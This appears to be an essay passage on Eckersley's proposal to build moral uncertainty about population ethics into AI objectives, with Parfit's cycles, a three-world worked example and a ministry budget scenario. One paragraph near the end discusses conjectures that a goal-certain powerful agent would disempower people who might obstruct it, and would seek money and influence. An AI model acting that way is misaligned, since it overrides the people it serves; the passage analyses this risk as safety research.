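Eckersley addressed this problem before chat models were in wide use. Many AI systems pursue an objective function, a formula that ranks all outcomes by scoring each one. The impossibility theorems in population ethics show that any such ranking must violate some strong moral intuition. Collecting human judgements instead of writing the formula by hand doesn't avoid this, because those people have the same conflicting intuitions. A system that turns their answers into a complete ranking must override some of them.

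Many philosophers choose the least bad violation and accept it. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system making high-stakes decisions, because the question is so uncertain and there is so little political agreement about it. The alternative was to build the uncertainty into the system's objective.

In the simplest version, the system may say that it can't rank two outcomes. Parfit's worlds illustrate how many comparisons it would have to leave open. Most people are inclined to accept that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. Together, these claims form a cycle. Leaving just one comparison open, such as the one between A and A+, doesn't break the cycle, because if A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+. Eckersley proves that every cycle of this kind requires leaving at least two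 comparisons open.

In a second version, the system assigns a probability to each claim, such as 70% to the claim that A+ is no worse than A. Any complete ranking makes at least one of the three claims false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, and at least one claim must have at least a one-in-three chance of being false. For a circle of *n* comparisons, that minimum is one in *n*.

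This limit is easy to meet when the circle is long. With 21 rounds, Parfit's argument has 43 comparisons, two per round plus the final one with A. A system could be almost 98% confident in each of them and still be consistent, even though they can't all be true. Its doubt about each comparison would be too small to show up in any single decision.

An agent that represents its uncertainty in this way still has to act. Suppose it gives equal confidence to the total view, the average view and strict negative utilitarianism, and must choose one of three worlds.

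| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 people at 10 and 10 at −10 | 99,900 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Happy | 1,000 people at 60 and 10 at −50 | 59,500 | 58.9 | 500 |
| Painless | 1,000 people at 50 | 50,000 | 50.0 | 0 |

Large beats Happy on total welfare and suffering, so it has a two-thirds probability of being better. Likewise, Happy beats Painless on total and average welfare, and Painless beats Large on average welfare and suffering. An agent that always switches to the world that is probably better will therefore cycle through the three worlds forever.

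One of Eckersley's suggested rules avoids this. The agent takes the option most likely to be best, provided it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks a person. Each of the three worlds is best on exactly one view, so there is no leader and the agent asks. Eckersley also lists doing nothing, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option, treating the undecided options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie. Eckersley concedes that none of them is ideal.

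Later work has weakened one part of this case. The joint paper and Spears and Budolfson's theorem, both from 2021, make accepting a theory that implies the repugnant conclusion look more respectable than it might have in 2019. But a paper by philosophers and economists can't create political agreement, which is still lacking. It also remains hard to say what an undecided agent should do, since every item on Eckersley's list has drawbacks in at least some cases.

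Eckersley gave another reason for uncertainty, based on two conjectures. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. The second is that an agent with uncertain goals will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of goals. For example, an agent convinced of the total view might regard everyone who prefers a smaller population as an obstacle to billions of happy lives. But uncertainty about population ethics may not reduce this risk. The total and average views disagree about how many people there should be, but an agent could use more money and influence to pursue either, so an agent unsure which is right might seek money and influence just as eagerly.

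For the ministry, asking a person seems the best option on the list, and it fits OpenAI's warning against models that decide what future society should choose. The developer would then have to train the agent to notice that the budget depends on a view about the 300 births and to ask officials who answer to voters, but would not have to train in any such view.

Before the first budget, the agent should ask officials how much a new life counts in general, and show them what each answer would lead to if the ministry applied it for fifty years. Eckersley warns that people giving feedback often miss important principles and can make chains of decisions that lead to bad outcomes. Officials who approve one small step at a time might accept every round of Parfit's argument and then be appalled by the resulting world.
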